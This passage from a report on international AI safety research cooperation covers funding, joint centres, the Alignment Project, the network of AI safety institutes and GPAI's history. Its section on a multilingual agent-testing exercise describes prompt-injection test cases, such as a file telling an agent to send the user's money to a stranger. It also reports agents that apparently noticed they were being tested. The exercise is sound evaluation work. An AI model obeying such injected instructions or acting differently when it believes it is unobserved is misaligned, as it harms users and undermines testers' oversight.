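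Relying on two companies also slowed the work. Researchers submitted full proposals by March 2025, and X-PAI later apologised for an "unexpected administrative delay of sponsoring companies". It eventually chose eight projects, which would cost between $2 million and $6.4 million in total at the advertised rate of $125,000 to $400,000 a year each for two years.

CSDE's *Call for Proposals* (2024) lists trustworthy AI as one of five priorities in that call, along with robotics, health, climate and efficient models. X-PAI's *2025 Funded Projects* lists five projects with researchers from both universities, on subjects such as pneumonia, sleep and the supply of perishable food, and three with researchers from only one. One of those three, a study of strategic behaviour when several AI systems interact, is the only project with "trustworthy" in its title, and all five of its researchers are at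 Washington. X-PAI's 2025 round therefore funded cross-border research and research close to AI safety, but no project that was plainly both.

Amazon and NVIDIA may have rejected joint safety proposals, or perhaps nobody submitted a good one. Either way, both companies sell products to AI developers, so they shouldn't make the final decision on research that might embarrass their customers. They could set the budget and broad priorities and let the universities' committees choose the projects. X-PAI could also reserve some money for safety teams from both countries.

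### Centres that concentrate on safety

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, or ELSA, is a network with no single campus. It started in September 2022 with 26 research institutions and companies, most of which had researchers in ELLIS, the machine-learning network that runs the shared doctorate. CISPA, a computer security research centre in Saarbrücken, Germany, coordinates it. The EU provided about €7.5 million and Britain and Switzerland another €2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022). Over the original three years, that averages about €128,000 per member per year, enough for perhaps one or two researchers each, so ELSA depends on people whose salaries come from elsewhere.

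Its researchers work on making AI systems robust against errors and attacks, training them without exposing private data, and keeping humans in control. Robustness and human control are clearly part of AI safety. Privacy is often closer to responsible AI, although a leak of medical records or passwords can do serious harm.

ELSA had published more than 120 papers by February 2024, 18 months after it started, according to CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the project's official report to the EU. In *ELSA*, Angelov (2026), who leads one of the project's research strands, puts the total at more than 200 by April 2026, with 80% in leading journals and conferences. With about €10 million in funding, that is less than €50,000 a paper. The cost of each additional paper was higher, because many of the researchers would have written papers anyway, and some of the early ones must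 have been under way before the grant began. Neither source separates papers by several member institutions from papers by a single group, so the totals are little help in judging whether ELSA made European safety research more joined up.

ELSA's shared testing platform is better evidence of what the network added. Since June 2023, researchers have been able to download data for six practical problems, submit their own systems and compare results. A single laboratory could build such a platform, but a network is more likely to get many laboratories to use it. ELSA also chose six small companies from 81 applicants to work with its researchers. In a later round, it gave another seven companies €60,000 each for six months of collaboration, according to idw's *Winners announced* (2025). Those seven worked in health, construction and field robotics, so the money probably helped European companies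 more than it reduced the largest risks from AI.

Some of the policy work deals more directly with those risks. Angelov lists a contribution to an EU AI Office workshop on loss of control, and a study of how AI affects cybersecurity risks, done with the organisation SaferAI. ELSA's researchers also prepared an expert study on how companies could meet transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Influence on regulators is hard to measure, but they asked for some of this work, which shows an interest that a count of papers would not.

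ELSA is also the only one of these centres whose first grant has reached its end. Its leaders asked the EU for at least another year, and CISPA reported that the European Commission had moved the end date from August 2025 to 31 August 2026. Fifteen more institutions then joined, although the network had little time left. In April 2026 Angelov listed several possible successors: a project on large multimodal models, an application to the EU still under review, another in negotiation, and a bid to the German government still in preparation. The network's some 40 institutions can stay in touch through ELLIS, but maintaining the testing platform will still require funding.

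The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) avoids most of these difficulties by belonging to one university. It works on technical AI safety within the AI research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), CHAI aims to redirect AI research towards provably beneficial systems and is funded by gifts from donors who share that aim. No foreign institution helps run CHAI, so it isn't a joint centre in the sense used here. Its international links come from individual researchers and its annual workshop. CHAI planned to invite about 250 people to the 2026 workshop, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

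CHAI is a useful comparison because it has lasted ten years without a treaty, a consortium or a government programme. Donors who care about safety can keep a centre focused on it, whereas a company or ministry with several goals may treat safety as one theme among many. But CHAI would have trouble if its donors changed their minds, and a purely American centre can do little to build trust between rival governments.

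### Who sets the agenda in Cape Town?

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is at the University of Cape Town, which launched it in September 2025 with the Global Center on AI Governance, which helps lead it (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund the hub. According to IDRC, it is the twelfth laboratory in the funder's network at African public universities and the first to focus on policy and governance.

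The hub aims to put African knowledge and priorities at the centre of global discussions of AI safety, according to *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) by AI4D, the British and Canadian programme that funds the network. Local knowledge can help researchers in Cape Town find problems that a team in London would miss, such as a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in isiXhosa, or criminals using cloned voices in a way that only works with South African mobile payments.

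African priorities can conflict with those of the two rich countries paying for the work. The hub's leaders presumably choose its individual projects, but British and Canadian officials decided that the programme's next laboratory would work on safety, peace and security, and they can decide whether to renew its funding. Researchers who know this may avoid topics that the funders wouldn't like, even if nobody tells them to. For instance, researchers at a hub in Cape Town might reasonably conclude that the greatest AI danger to South Africans comes from a British company's product, but hesitate to say so.

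An African centre has few good alternative funders, since its own government may have little money for this work and a technology company would bring a worse conflict of interest. The existing funders could reduce their own conflict of interest by paying for at least five years at a time and letting a mostly African committee choose the projects. An African government or university could also pay a small share, which would give it a reason to ask what the hub was doing. The hub would best show its independence by turning down a topic its funders want or publishing a conclusion they dislike.

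The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* describes the hub's subject as the risks, harms and opportunities of AI, which is much broader than safety. The hub had only aims when it launched.

### Stanford's proposal for a multilateral institute

All these centres depend on a few universities, companies or aid agencies. Zhang and colleagues proposed a centre that governments would run together, the Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI). Their proposal developed an idea from the US National Security Commission on AI, which asked Congress in 2021 to authorise and fund such an institute.

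MAIRI would have had a laboratory at an established American university, with researchers working on basic AI, its applications and how to govern it. It would also have run conferences, fellowships and short residencies for people who couldn't leave their jobs for long. The host university would have employed the permanent staff and managed the institute day to day. NSF would have provided the first American money through a cooperative agreement. If MAIRI had succeeded, the government could later have considered turning it into a federally funded research and development centre.

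The members would be "like-minded" governments that signed a founding agreement and contributed money, staff, data or equipment according to their means. Zhang and colleagues mention nine countries that already worked closely with the United States, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They suggest starting with a few members, because negotiating with many countries would take longer. They advise against choosing members for their skill in a particular field, since a country with less expertise might be more committed to the institute.

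MAIRI's governing body of member states would set the strategy and broad research priorities, and an independent committee of academics would choose projects through an open competition. This is a much better division of power than X-PAI's, in which the sponsors pick the winners. Members would pay into a common fund for running costs, and governments, companies and foundations could finance particular projects. The proposal also suggests that the founders consider an endowment.

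The strongest reason to doubt the plan is that the institute would have been less multilateral than its name suggests. The United States would have hosted it, chosen the founding members and, at least at first, appointed the chair. Reinforcing American leadership in AI was also one of the stated arguments for MAIRI, and a French or Japanese finance minister might wonder why their taxpayers should support that aim instead of a laboratory at home. In return, member countries would have had access to the facilities, their researchers could have taken part remotely, and the members could have decided to rotate the chair. South Korea's willingness to pay for a lab at NYU also shows that some governments will accept an American host if their own researchers benefit enough.

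Deciding who can join is harder. If only democracies join, they can agree more easily on privacy and free inquiry and worry less about spies. But without China, they would struggle to develop checks that Beijing would trust. MAIRI's purpose was to promote democratic values, responsible AI and American competitiveness rather than to develop such checks, and research on risks was one part of the programme.

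Funding was another weakness. Zhang and colleagues concede that cooperative agreements tend to be small, and $4 million a year would pay for little at an institute with its own laboratory, staff and eventually computers. They also admit that they found little systematic evidence on how well any of their three legal forms had worked. Their case for a cooperative agreement therefore rests mostly on speed and flexibility, which are sensible reasons for using one to start an institute but don't show that the institute would do good research.

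Congress does not appear to have created MAIRI. The government did expand its domestic programme, from 18 national AI institutes when the Stanford group was writing to 25 in NITRD's official report, *FY25 National AI Institutes*. Those institutes did not need foreign governments' agreement, and members of Congress could point to jobs in their own states.

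## Joint grants, shared computing and joint testing

Governments that won't found an institute together may still share a grant competition, lend each other computing time or test the same AI systems. These arrangements cost less than a joint centre and are easier to end. They can also give universities resources that few of them have.

### What universities lack

How much help a university needs depends on the experiment. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for dangerous advice and record the answers, though asking a million times costs money. Researchers studying what happens inside a model need its weights (the numbers it learned in training), which the leading companies mostly keep private. A university can instead download a model with public weights, but it may not have the hardware to run the largest ones. Government secrecy hinders tests for knowledge of biological weapons, and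 these tests may also require a version of the model without safeguards.

Access to computing remained a problem in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers researchers cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", according to *The Alignment Project*, the website for its alignment grants. Canada's experience suggests that money doesn't solve the problem quickly. The government gave the Digital Research Alliance of Canada C$40 million to expand computing for AI researchers from 2021. Much of the work ran one to two years late, according to the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), an internal review by the federal industry department, ISED. The main delays were in buying the machines, because many organisations were involved in the decisions and equipment was scarce. The evaluation covers the period up to March 2025, so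 access may have improved since then.

Companies also give state institutes model access that most universities don't get. UK AISI tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top models. State institutes still have to ration their resources. In 2026 INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing, access and expertise.

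UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that advice, along with the Canadian AI Safety Institute's argument that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold material such as datasets on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. This rule is sensible, but it means that a professor outside government may read that a model passed a biological test and have no way to repeat the test.

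All this evidence comes from governments and their institutes, some of which are looking for academic partners. None of it measures how many university projects fail for lack of computing or access.

### How a joint call works

Before opening a joint call, funders have to agree on a topic and on who will judge the proposals. In a parallel review, each funder assesses every proposal, and a team gets money only if every funder approves. Suppose two funders each support one proposal in five. If they judged independently, only one joint proposal in 25 would succeed. Good proposals tend to impress both funders, so the real odds would be better, but still worse than for a project in one country. Having one funder review proposals for both avoids this problem, provided the other trusts a foreign agency's judgement.

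Canada and France used a single review for their joint AI call and announced the results in November 2025. France's research funder, ANR, opened the call in July 2024, and French team leaders had to register by 15 October. NSERC, the Canadian funder for natural science and engineering, explained the process in a webinar, *Canada-France call on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the following February, which was too late for Canadian applicants who didn't know a registered French team.

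The French leader had to send ANR one proposal for the whole team by 27 March. The Canadian leader had to send NSERC a copy by 31 March, with a budget and short statements on matters such as training and benefits to Canada. The Canadian funders checked that their applicants were eligible, and everyone on both sides had to declare any links to foreign organisations that Canada considers a security risk. ANR assessed the science and ranked the proposals, and the funders then decided which to support. The process took 16 months from the opening of the call to the results, which is long for projects on generative AI.

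Under NSERC's *Canada-France call for proposals on artificial intelligence*, each country paid its own researchers. NSERC and its sister agencies for social science and health could together give each project up to C$100,000 a year for two or three years. IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, could add C$20,000 a year.

The Canadian side awarded C$3,292,500 to 10 projects. The table of grants in NSERC's *Funding decision* includes IVADO's C$300,000 in that total, although IVADO's *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025) could give the impression that it was additional. France's contribution is on top of the total. ANR had not yet completed its administrative and financial checks when it published the same 10 projects in its *Liste des projets franco-canadiens sélectionnés* (2025).

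Judging by their titles, only two of the ten concern AI safety. ProML, led from Toronto and the École normale supérieure in Paris, is about "proof-carrying" machine-learning models. Proof-carrying software comes with a mathematical proof that it has some property, and users can check the proof without trusting the programmer. A model of this kind might come with a proof that small changes to a photograph can't alter its answer. REGARD, led from McGill and Aix-Marseille, is about testing generative AI in real-world conditions. McGill University's *Two McGill professors awarded funding for AI research through Canada-France collaboration* (2025) describes it as work on reasoning and responsible AI, so it may belong more to the wider field of responsible AI.

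The two projects together received C$652,500, about 20% of the Canadian money. The other projects include a design for wind-assisted ships, forecasts of epidemics and a search for new drugs. The mix is this broad because the funders' topic was either generative AI or the safety and security of embedded AI (AI built into devices such as cars). A team with no interest in safety could apply under generative AI, so funders who want safety research should make it a requirement.

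### The Alignment Project

UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that makes safety a requirement. The fund started in July 2025 with more than £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

The other companies funding it are Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Public money comes from Britain, Canada and Australia, and the remaining funders are mostly philanthropies and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

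More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 winners were in eight countries. Fewer than 8% of all applications succeeded, compared with more than half of those shortlisted.

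Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get cloud computing and credits for using companies' models through an API, which lets programs send questions to a model automatically. When the fund opened, the UK Government announced up to £5 million in AWS credits. UK AISI can assign one of its alignment researchers to discuss ideas with a project's team. For a mathematician or economist new to AI, regular conversations with a specialist could help as much as the computing. Private funders may also invest in work that could become a business.

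One of the grants went to Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, who studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million conversations, a laboratory that tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 50 million conversations a day would fail about 50 times a day. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that already exist for rare events.

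Other grants take different approaches. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. Economists at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can follow.

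Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI doesn't say in its announcement whether he had any part in the decision to fund LawZero. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field as small as alignment research, which is a good reason to publish the rules for dealing with them.

The companies have a conflict of interest too, since the research could embarrass them. UK AISI doesn't say whether any of the expert reviewers or board members worked for the funders. If none did, the arrangement is better than the one at X-PAI, the partnership between the universities of Washington and Tsukuba, where Amazon and NVIDIA make the final choice.

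It's less clear whether the fund will last. In February 2026, UK AISI and the British government said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI said on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A one-off grant can pay for an experiment, but a university will hesitate to create a permanent post in alignment if the funding may not be renewed.

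### What Britain promised Canada and France

Canada's part in the Alignment Project is the clearest result of its broader agreement with Britain. In the UK Government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (May 2024), the two governments promised to share expertise on testing, choose research priorities together, make secondments easier and share computing. UK AISI was to let its Canadian counterpart use part of its priority allocation on the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing for AI, for their joint research.

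The Government of Canada (2025) pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. CIFAR is funding four projects, including Jiang's. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, each gets C$165,000 for one year and may get funding for a second. The first year comes to C$660,000, and extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the original pledge.

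All four project leaders work in Canada, at the universities of Toronto and Alberta, so Canada's money went to its own researchers, as it did in the call with France. This time, however, the teams did not each need a foreign partner. The Canadians gained a place in an international programme and help from its experts, and they can choose whether to write papers with British researchers.

The two countries have made less visible progress on computing. They signed a separate memorandum, the UK Government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), in January 2024. In November 2025 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, signed another to build on it. EPCC (2025) says the two will share knowledge on subjects such as researcher access and job scheduling, and that their staff may serve on each other's review committees. This could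 help Canada avoid more delays like those of the past few years. But it doesn't give Canadian researchers time on Edinburgh's machines, and there is little public sign that UK AISI has shared its computing allocation or that the institutes have exchanged staff.

Britain promised less in its partnership with Inria, the French national institute for digital science. The UK Government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024) announced in February that Inria and UK AISI would jointly support safe and responsible AI. The press release also mentions £800,000, but that was to help British and French researchers bid together for grants such as those from Horizon Europe. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* is one sentence long and gives no budget, project or date.

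Most of the later developments were further agreements. In July 2025 UK AISI and INESIA committed to more technical workshops, according to the UK Government's *UK and France partner on navigation systems to protect critical infrastructure*. On the same occasion Inria signed an agreement with University College London. The French treasury, DG Trésor, describes this as the creation of a joint AI research centre, which would build on their existing work together. The centre could be more useful than the original announcement because it involves a university with its own researchers and students. But it covers AI in general, and joint safety research by Inria and UK AISI is hard to find.

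Britain continues to sign such agreements. In the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (May 2026), UK AISI and Australia's institute agreed to share research findings and information about what the most advanced systems can do. This pact is more specific than the Inria notice, but outsiders will find it hard to check because much of what the institutes share will presumably be confidential. In the Canadian case, the governments delivered the part that had a budget and an application deadline, while the computing and secondments had neither, at least publicly.

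### The network of institutes

Testing is easier to share than computing, because each institute can do part of the work at home. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for this purpose in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

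In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes the network's testing work well, but it drops the word "safety", and governments can measure a danger without committing to act on it.

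The network finished its first guidance document in 2026 and presented it in Seoul, alongside a leading machine-learning conference. The guidance is for independent evaluators, including those outside government, and university groups can use it without joining the network. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can, so that testers don't underestimate the model.

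### Testing agents in nine languages

The network's most informative joint exercise so far was its third, on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. It followed exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI. Every founding member except the United States appears among the participants. The participants published first results in July 2025 and a full account in January 2026. In the full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress that their aim was more to learn how to test agents than to rank models.

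Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI led a separate strand on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Singapore's team started with 156 tasks in English, which put agents in three kinds of situation. It took most of them from public benchmarks, and Kenya's representatives wrote a further set on fraud. The partners then translated the tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also adapted more than 130 simulated tools per language, such as programs that imitate a search engine or an email account. This was harder than translating the tasks, because a name changed in a task also had to change in every tool that used it.

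| Situation | Example | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | Refuses outright |
| The request is harmless, but something the agent reads contains a harmful instruction | A file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignores or rejects the instruction without refusing the user's request |
| The request is harmless, but the agent could carry it out unsafely | Post several tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | Finishes the task without doing harm, or asks for clarification |

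Singapore's team ran every task once on Model A, a large private model, and once on Model B, a smaller one with public weights. People fluent in each language then read the agents' attempts step by step and marked each one as a pass or a fail. Two other models, C and D, marked the same attempts so that the partners could find out how far AI judges can replace human ones. Seah and colleagues don't name any of the four models.

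Model A passed an average of 46% of the tasks, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%. Some pass rates reached about 99% in the network's previous exercise, which tested ordinary conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model may be much less safe once it has tools, even if it behaves well in conversation.

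These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent that couldn't operate its tools could fail even a harmless task, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Attempts that the annotators couldn't judge also counted in the total, which lowered the rate further. A pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that Model A did something dangerous in the other 54% of cases.

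The differences between languages need similar care because, with 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Model A did better in English than in most other languages, but Model B didn't, and no language was consistently safer across task types. Translation mistakes probably caused some of the variation.

The clearest argument for testing across borders came from comparing the AI judges with human annotators. Model C's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 15% to 36% of attempts, depending on the language, and Model D's on 23% to 41%. In one case an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both models were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

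The AI judge's marks differed most from the human annotators' in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. American and British laboratories would be most tempted to rely on an AI judge in these languages, because they have few staff who speak them. The human marks weren't perfect either, since annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm, for example whether it was safe to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. But a partner in Nairobi can at least notice when the judge gets the Kiswahili wrong.

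Some agents also seemed to realise they were being tested. One made up personal details for a false identity and then warned that people should use "such simulations responsibly". The annotators counted at least two such cases for Model A in English and five for Model B. If agents behave differently when they think a task is simulated, their test results may not predict how they handle a customer's bank account. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, which would take even more work to translate.

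The partners also tried variations separately. France's institute rewrote the instructions for the AI judges and tested another model, while South Korea's varied the models' size and settings. Larger models generally passed more often, with one exception that the South Korean institute couldn't explain. An advantage of dividing the work this way is that these additions required little extra work from the other participants.

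In 2024, Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) its AI safety institute. Basing the institute at a university can make it easier for professors and doctoral students to help design tests and publish the methods. The exercise's report lists about 70 contributors from all the participating countries without their employers, so it's hard to tell how much of the work NTU's researchers did. A university in Malaysia or Ghana gains access only if the institute invites it or publishes enough for others to use.

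### Do state institutes widen access?

UK AISI invites academics anywhere to propose a project. Applicants send a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word statement, according to UK AISI's *Academic Engagement*. Projects usually last four to six months, and UK AISI may provide money or computing case by case. It intends to publish the results.

Its examples of past partners are Sergey Levine at Berkeley, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and a group at Oxford. They are obvious people to ask, but they would also find it easier than most researchers to get money and computing elsewhere. Kolter also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Without figures on who applied and who was accepted, outsiders can't tell whether the open invitation has brought in anyone new.

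The Alignment Project reaches more people because it ran an open competition and helped shortlisted applicants with their proposals. Applications came from 42 countries, but winners came from only 8. The best proposals may have come from those eight countries, or researchers elsewhere may have had less experience writing proposals. UK AISI could find out by publishing success rates by country and offering help before the shortlist as well as after it.

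Recipients mainly get money, computing and advice. API credits let them use a company's model more often, but on much the same terms as a paying customer. The credits don't include permission to examine a private model's weights or to test a version without its safeguards. So the institutes have widened access to computing, but the deeper access that companies give the institutes is mostly limited to institute staff and chosen partners.

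Some of that restriction is reasonable, since a leaked model without safeguards could do a lot of harm. But institutes could let outside researchers design experiments, have institute staff run them, and return whatever results are safe to publish. Staff time would limit the number of experiments, but even ten a year, chosen in an open competition, would let academics without the right contacts test ideas on systems they would otherwise never get to study.

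## How the Global Partnership on AI's expert support centres are organised

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has three expert support centres: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo. They do much of the work of arranging meetings, hiring contractors and keeping projects on schedule, which volunteer experts rarely have time to do. Canada, France and Japan each pay for their own centre, but the centres serve experts from all of GPAI's members. This arrangement allowed GPAI to start work without a large common budget, but it also gave the host countries more influence than the other members.

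GPAI works mainly on responsible AI. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which governed it before it merged with the OECD's AI policy work, include five principles for trustworthy AI, one of which covers robustness, security and safety. The terms also exclude work on national defence.

### The Franco-Canadian plan

In June 2018, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted to create an international panel on AI. Canada held the G7 presidency that year, and France took over in 2019. (Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) puts both presidencies a year too early.) According to Simonite's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020), the panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the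 panel would write reports at its members' request and help guide AI policy.

By May 2019 Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest in the panel, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Canada and France hoped to launch it at the G7 summit in Biarritz that summer. The White House objected that it would be unnecessary bureaucracy and could hold back AI development, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts*. Cédric O, France's digital minister, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country".

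France and Canada continued without the Americans. In October 2019 Macron announced that the partnership would have centres in Paris and Montreal, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The partnership's secretariat would be at the OECD, a Paris-based organisation that now has 38 mostly wealthy member countries.

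The United States reversed its position and agreed to join in May 2020. *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology". Brookings adds that the Trump administration wanted to shape the new body and disliked any association with the climate panel, so American membership led to the name "Global Partnership". But the project already had that name when Simonite wrote about it in January 2020, so any American influence on the name must have come before the United States agreed to join.

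Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020 (UK government, *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). China was not a founder and has not joined.

### Two centres and four working groups

GPAI's experts began in four working groups, and each centre looked after two of them. Tokyo joined four years later with a different task.

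| Centre | Host | Opened | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | CEIMIA, which Canada and Quebec created for this purpose | 2020 | Responsible AI, including the response to the pandemic, and data governance |
| Paris | Inria | 2020 | The future of work, and innovation and commercialisation |
| Tokyo | NICT, Japan's national institute for communications technology | 1 July 2024 | Projects on generative AI |

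Under the first design, a working group proposed each project, and a steering committee of government representatives and experts combined the proposals into an annual work plan. GPAI's Executive Council, on which every member had a seat, then approved the plan. The centre organised the group's meetings, handled contracts and managed any money that members or outside donors gave to the project. At least three experts led each project, and all of them had to approve the result before it was published.

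The experts were unpaid. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) lists 100 to 150 of them, each expected to volunteer about six to eight hours a month. That totals 600 to 1,200 hours a month, roughly the work of four to eight full-time employees, split among at least 100 people. Without paid staff at the centres, the experts could have discussed a dataset or a piece of software but would have struggled to build one.

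The Tokyo centre grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 agreed in 2023 on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan offered to host a centre for research that would help put these into practice. GPAI's ministers approved the offer on 13 December 2023, according to NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). The centre's focus on advanced systems is closer to AI safety than the other two centres' original tasks were. Its first head was Yuko Harayama, a Japanese economist and former deputy director at the OECD. Two days after the centre opened, GPAI's ministers announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's AI work.

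### Ownership, money and mandate

Brookings blames GPAI's difficulties on its structure, its budget and disagreement about its purpose. It argues that Canada and France really wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and that because the Canadian and French centres organised all the substantive work, other governments had no clear way to contribute and felt little ownership.

The rules gave the other members a lot of power. They approved every project and decided which centre would support which working group. Each could nominate up to three experts, and a single member could stop a centre from accepting significant outside money or help for a project. But the Executive Council normally met only three times a year, and the centres ran things between meetings. The OECD's secretariat couldn't limit the centres' power, because the rules kept it out of the technical and substantive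 side of the experts' work. A government that wanted its own research institute to support a project needed the Executive Council's permission. Brookings names no government that complained, but its explanation fits these rules.

Funding was also uncertain. Governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre, according to Brookings, and GPAI had attracted members partly by telling them they would have to pay little. This uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

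Shortly before the merger, GPAI had 29 members, counting the EU, and each was supposed to contribute €54,000 a year. If all of them had paid, GPAI would have received about €1.57 million (roughly $1.7 million) in membership fees, between a quarter and a third of what Brookings recommends. The actual total may have been lower, since the contributions were voluntary and the Executive Council could grant exceptions.

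But these fees paid only for the secretariat. Canada had promised up to C$15 million over five years, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. If all of it went to the Montreal centre, the centre received about US$2.2 million a year at 2020 exchange rates. Together with the fees, that comes to nearly US$4 million a year, and French spending on the Paris centre could have brought GPAI close to Brookings' minimum.

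GPAI's bigger financial problem may therefore have been that it couldn't move money to where it was needed. Members' fees could not support the centres, and Canada had little reason to pay for a project that the Paris centre was running. The 2022 rules provided for a common pool of seed money for projects, but the pool depended on procedures that the Executive Council still had to write, more than two years after GPAI began.

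Many experts joined GPAI expecting to make policy recommendations, as its 2018 mandate seemed to promise. But the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy through bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should provide practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings says this frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results.

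The 2020 founding statement leaned towards the governments' view, since it emphasised research and applied activities. The 2022 rules were more explicit that GPAI would focus on applying AI rather than developing "high-level AI norms or policy". But they also called for projects that would inform members' policies, and allowed experts to recommend how organisations should adopt AI. An expert who tested a hiring system and found it unfair could presumably advise employers on how to use it, but might not know whether GPAI would let her recommend a law against it.

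### The merger with the OECD

The immediate cause of the merger was an expiring memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD, under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat until December 2023. The members tried to negotiate a replacement that year but failed, according to the concept note that set out the merger (GPAI, 2024). They extended the old arrangement for six months, to 30 June 2024, and a working group that initially had 18 members looked for a more permanent one.

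The working group said GPAI could either keep its structure but move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a single partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. Moving out would have preserved more of the independence that Canada and France wanted, but GPAI would have needed a new host, and probably more money, within a few months. A single partnership would avoid paying for two overlapping secretariats, but would make GPAI in effect an OECD programme.

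The Executive Council chose the single partnership on 7 March 2024. In early June it approved the plan only on condition that the working group clarify what the centres would do, and it discussed further changes on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June to comment, and GPAI would treat silence as approval. They announced the merger on 3 July.

All members of the merged partnership sit in the Plenary, which meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions, and a Council of ministers meets annually to set the general direction. GPAI's experts and the OECD's network of AI experts merged into a single community.

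Each centre has a seat on the Steering Group, where it can propose projects, and attends the Plenary as an observer, which allows it to join discussions but not decisions. This gives the centres a stronger formal position than before, since the old steering committee had no seats for them. In practice, though, they lost much of their control over the work. The OECD secretariat now coordinates the expert community and drafts the official reports, so the centres no longer organise all the substantive work. The merger addressed the complaint about Canadian and French control mainly by moving that control to the OECD.

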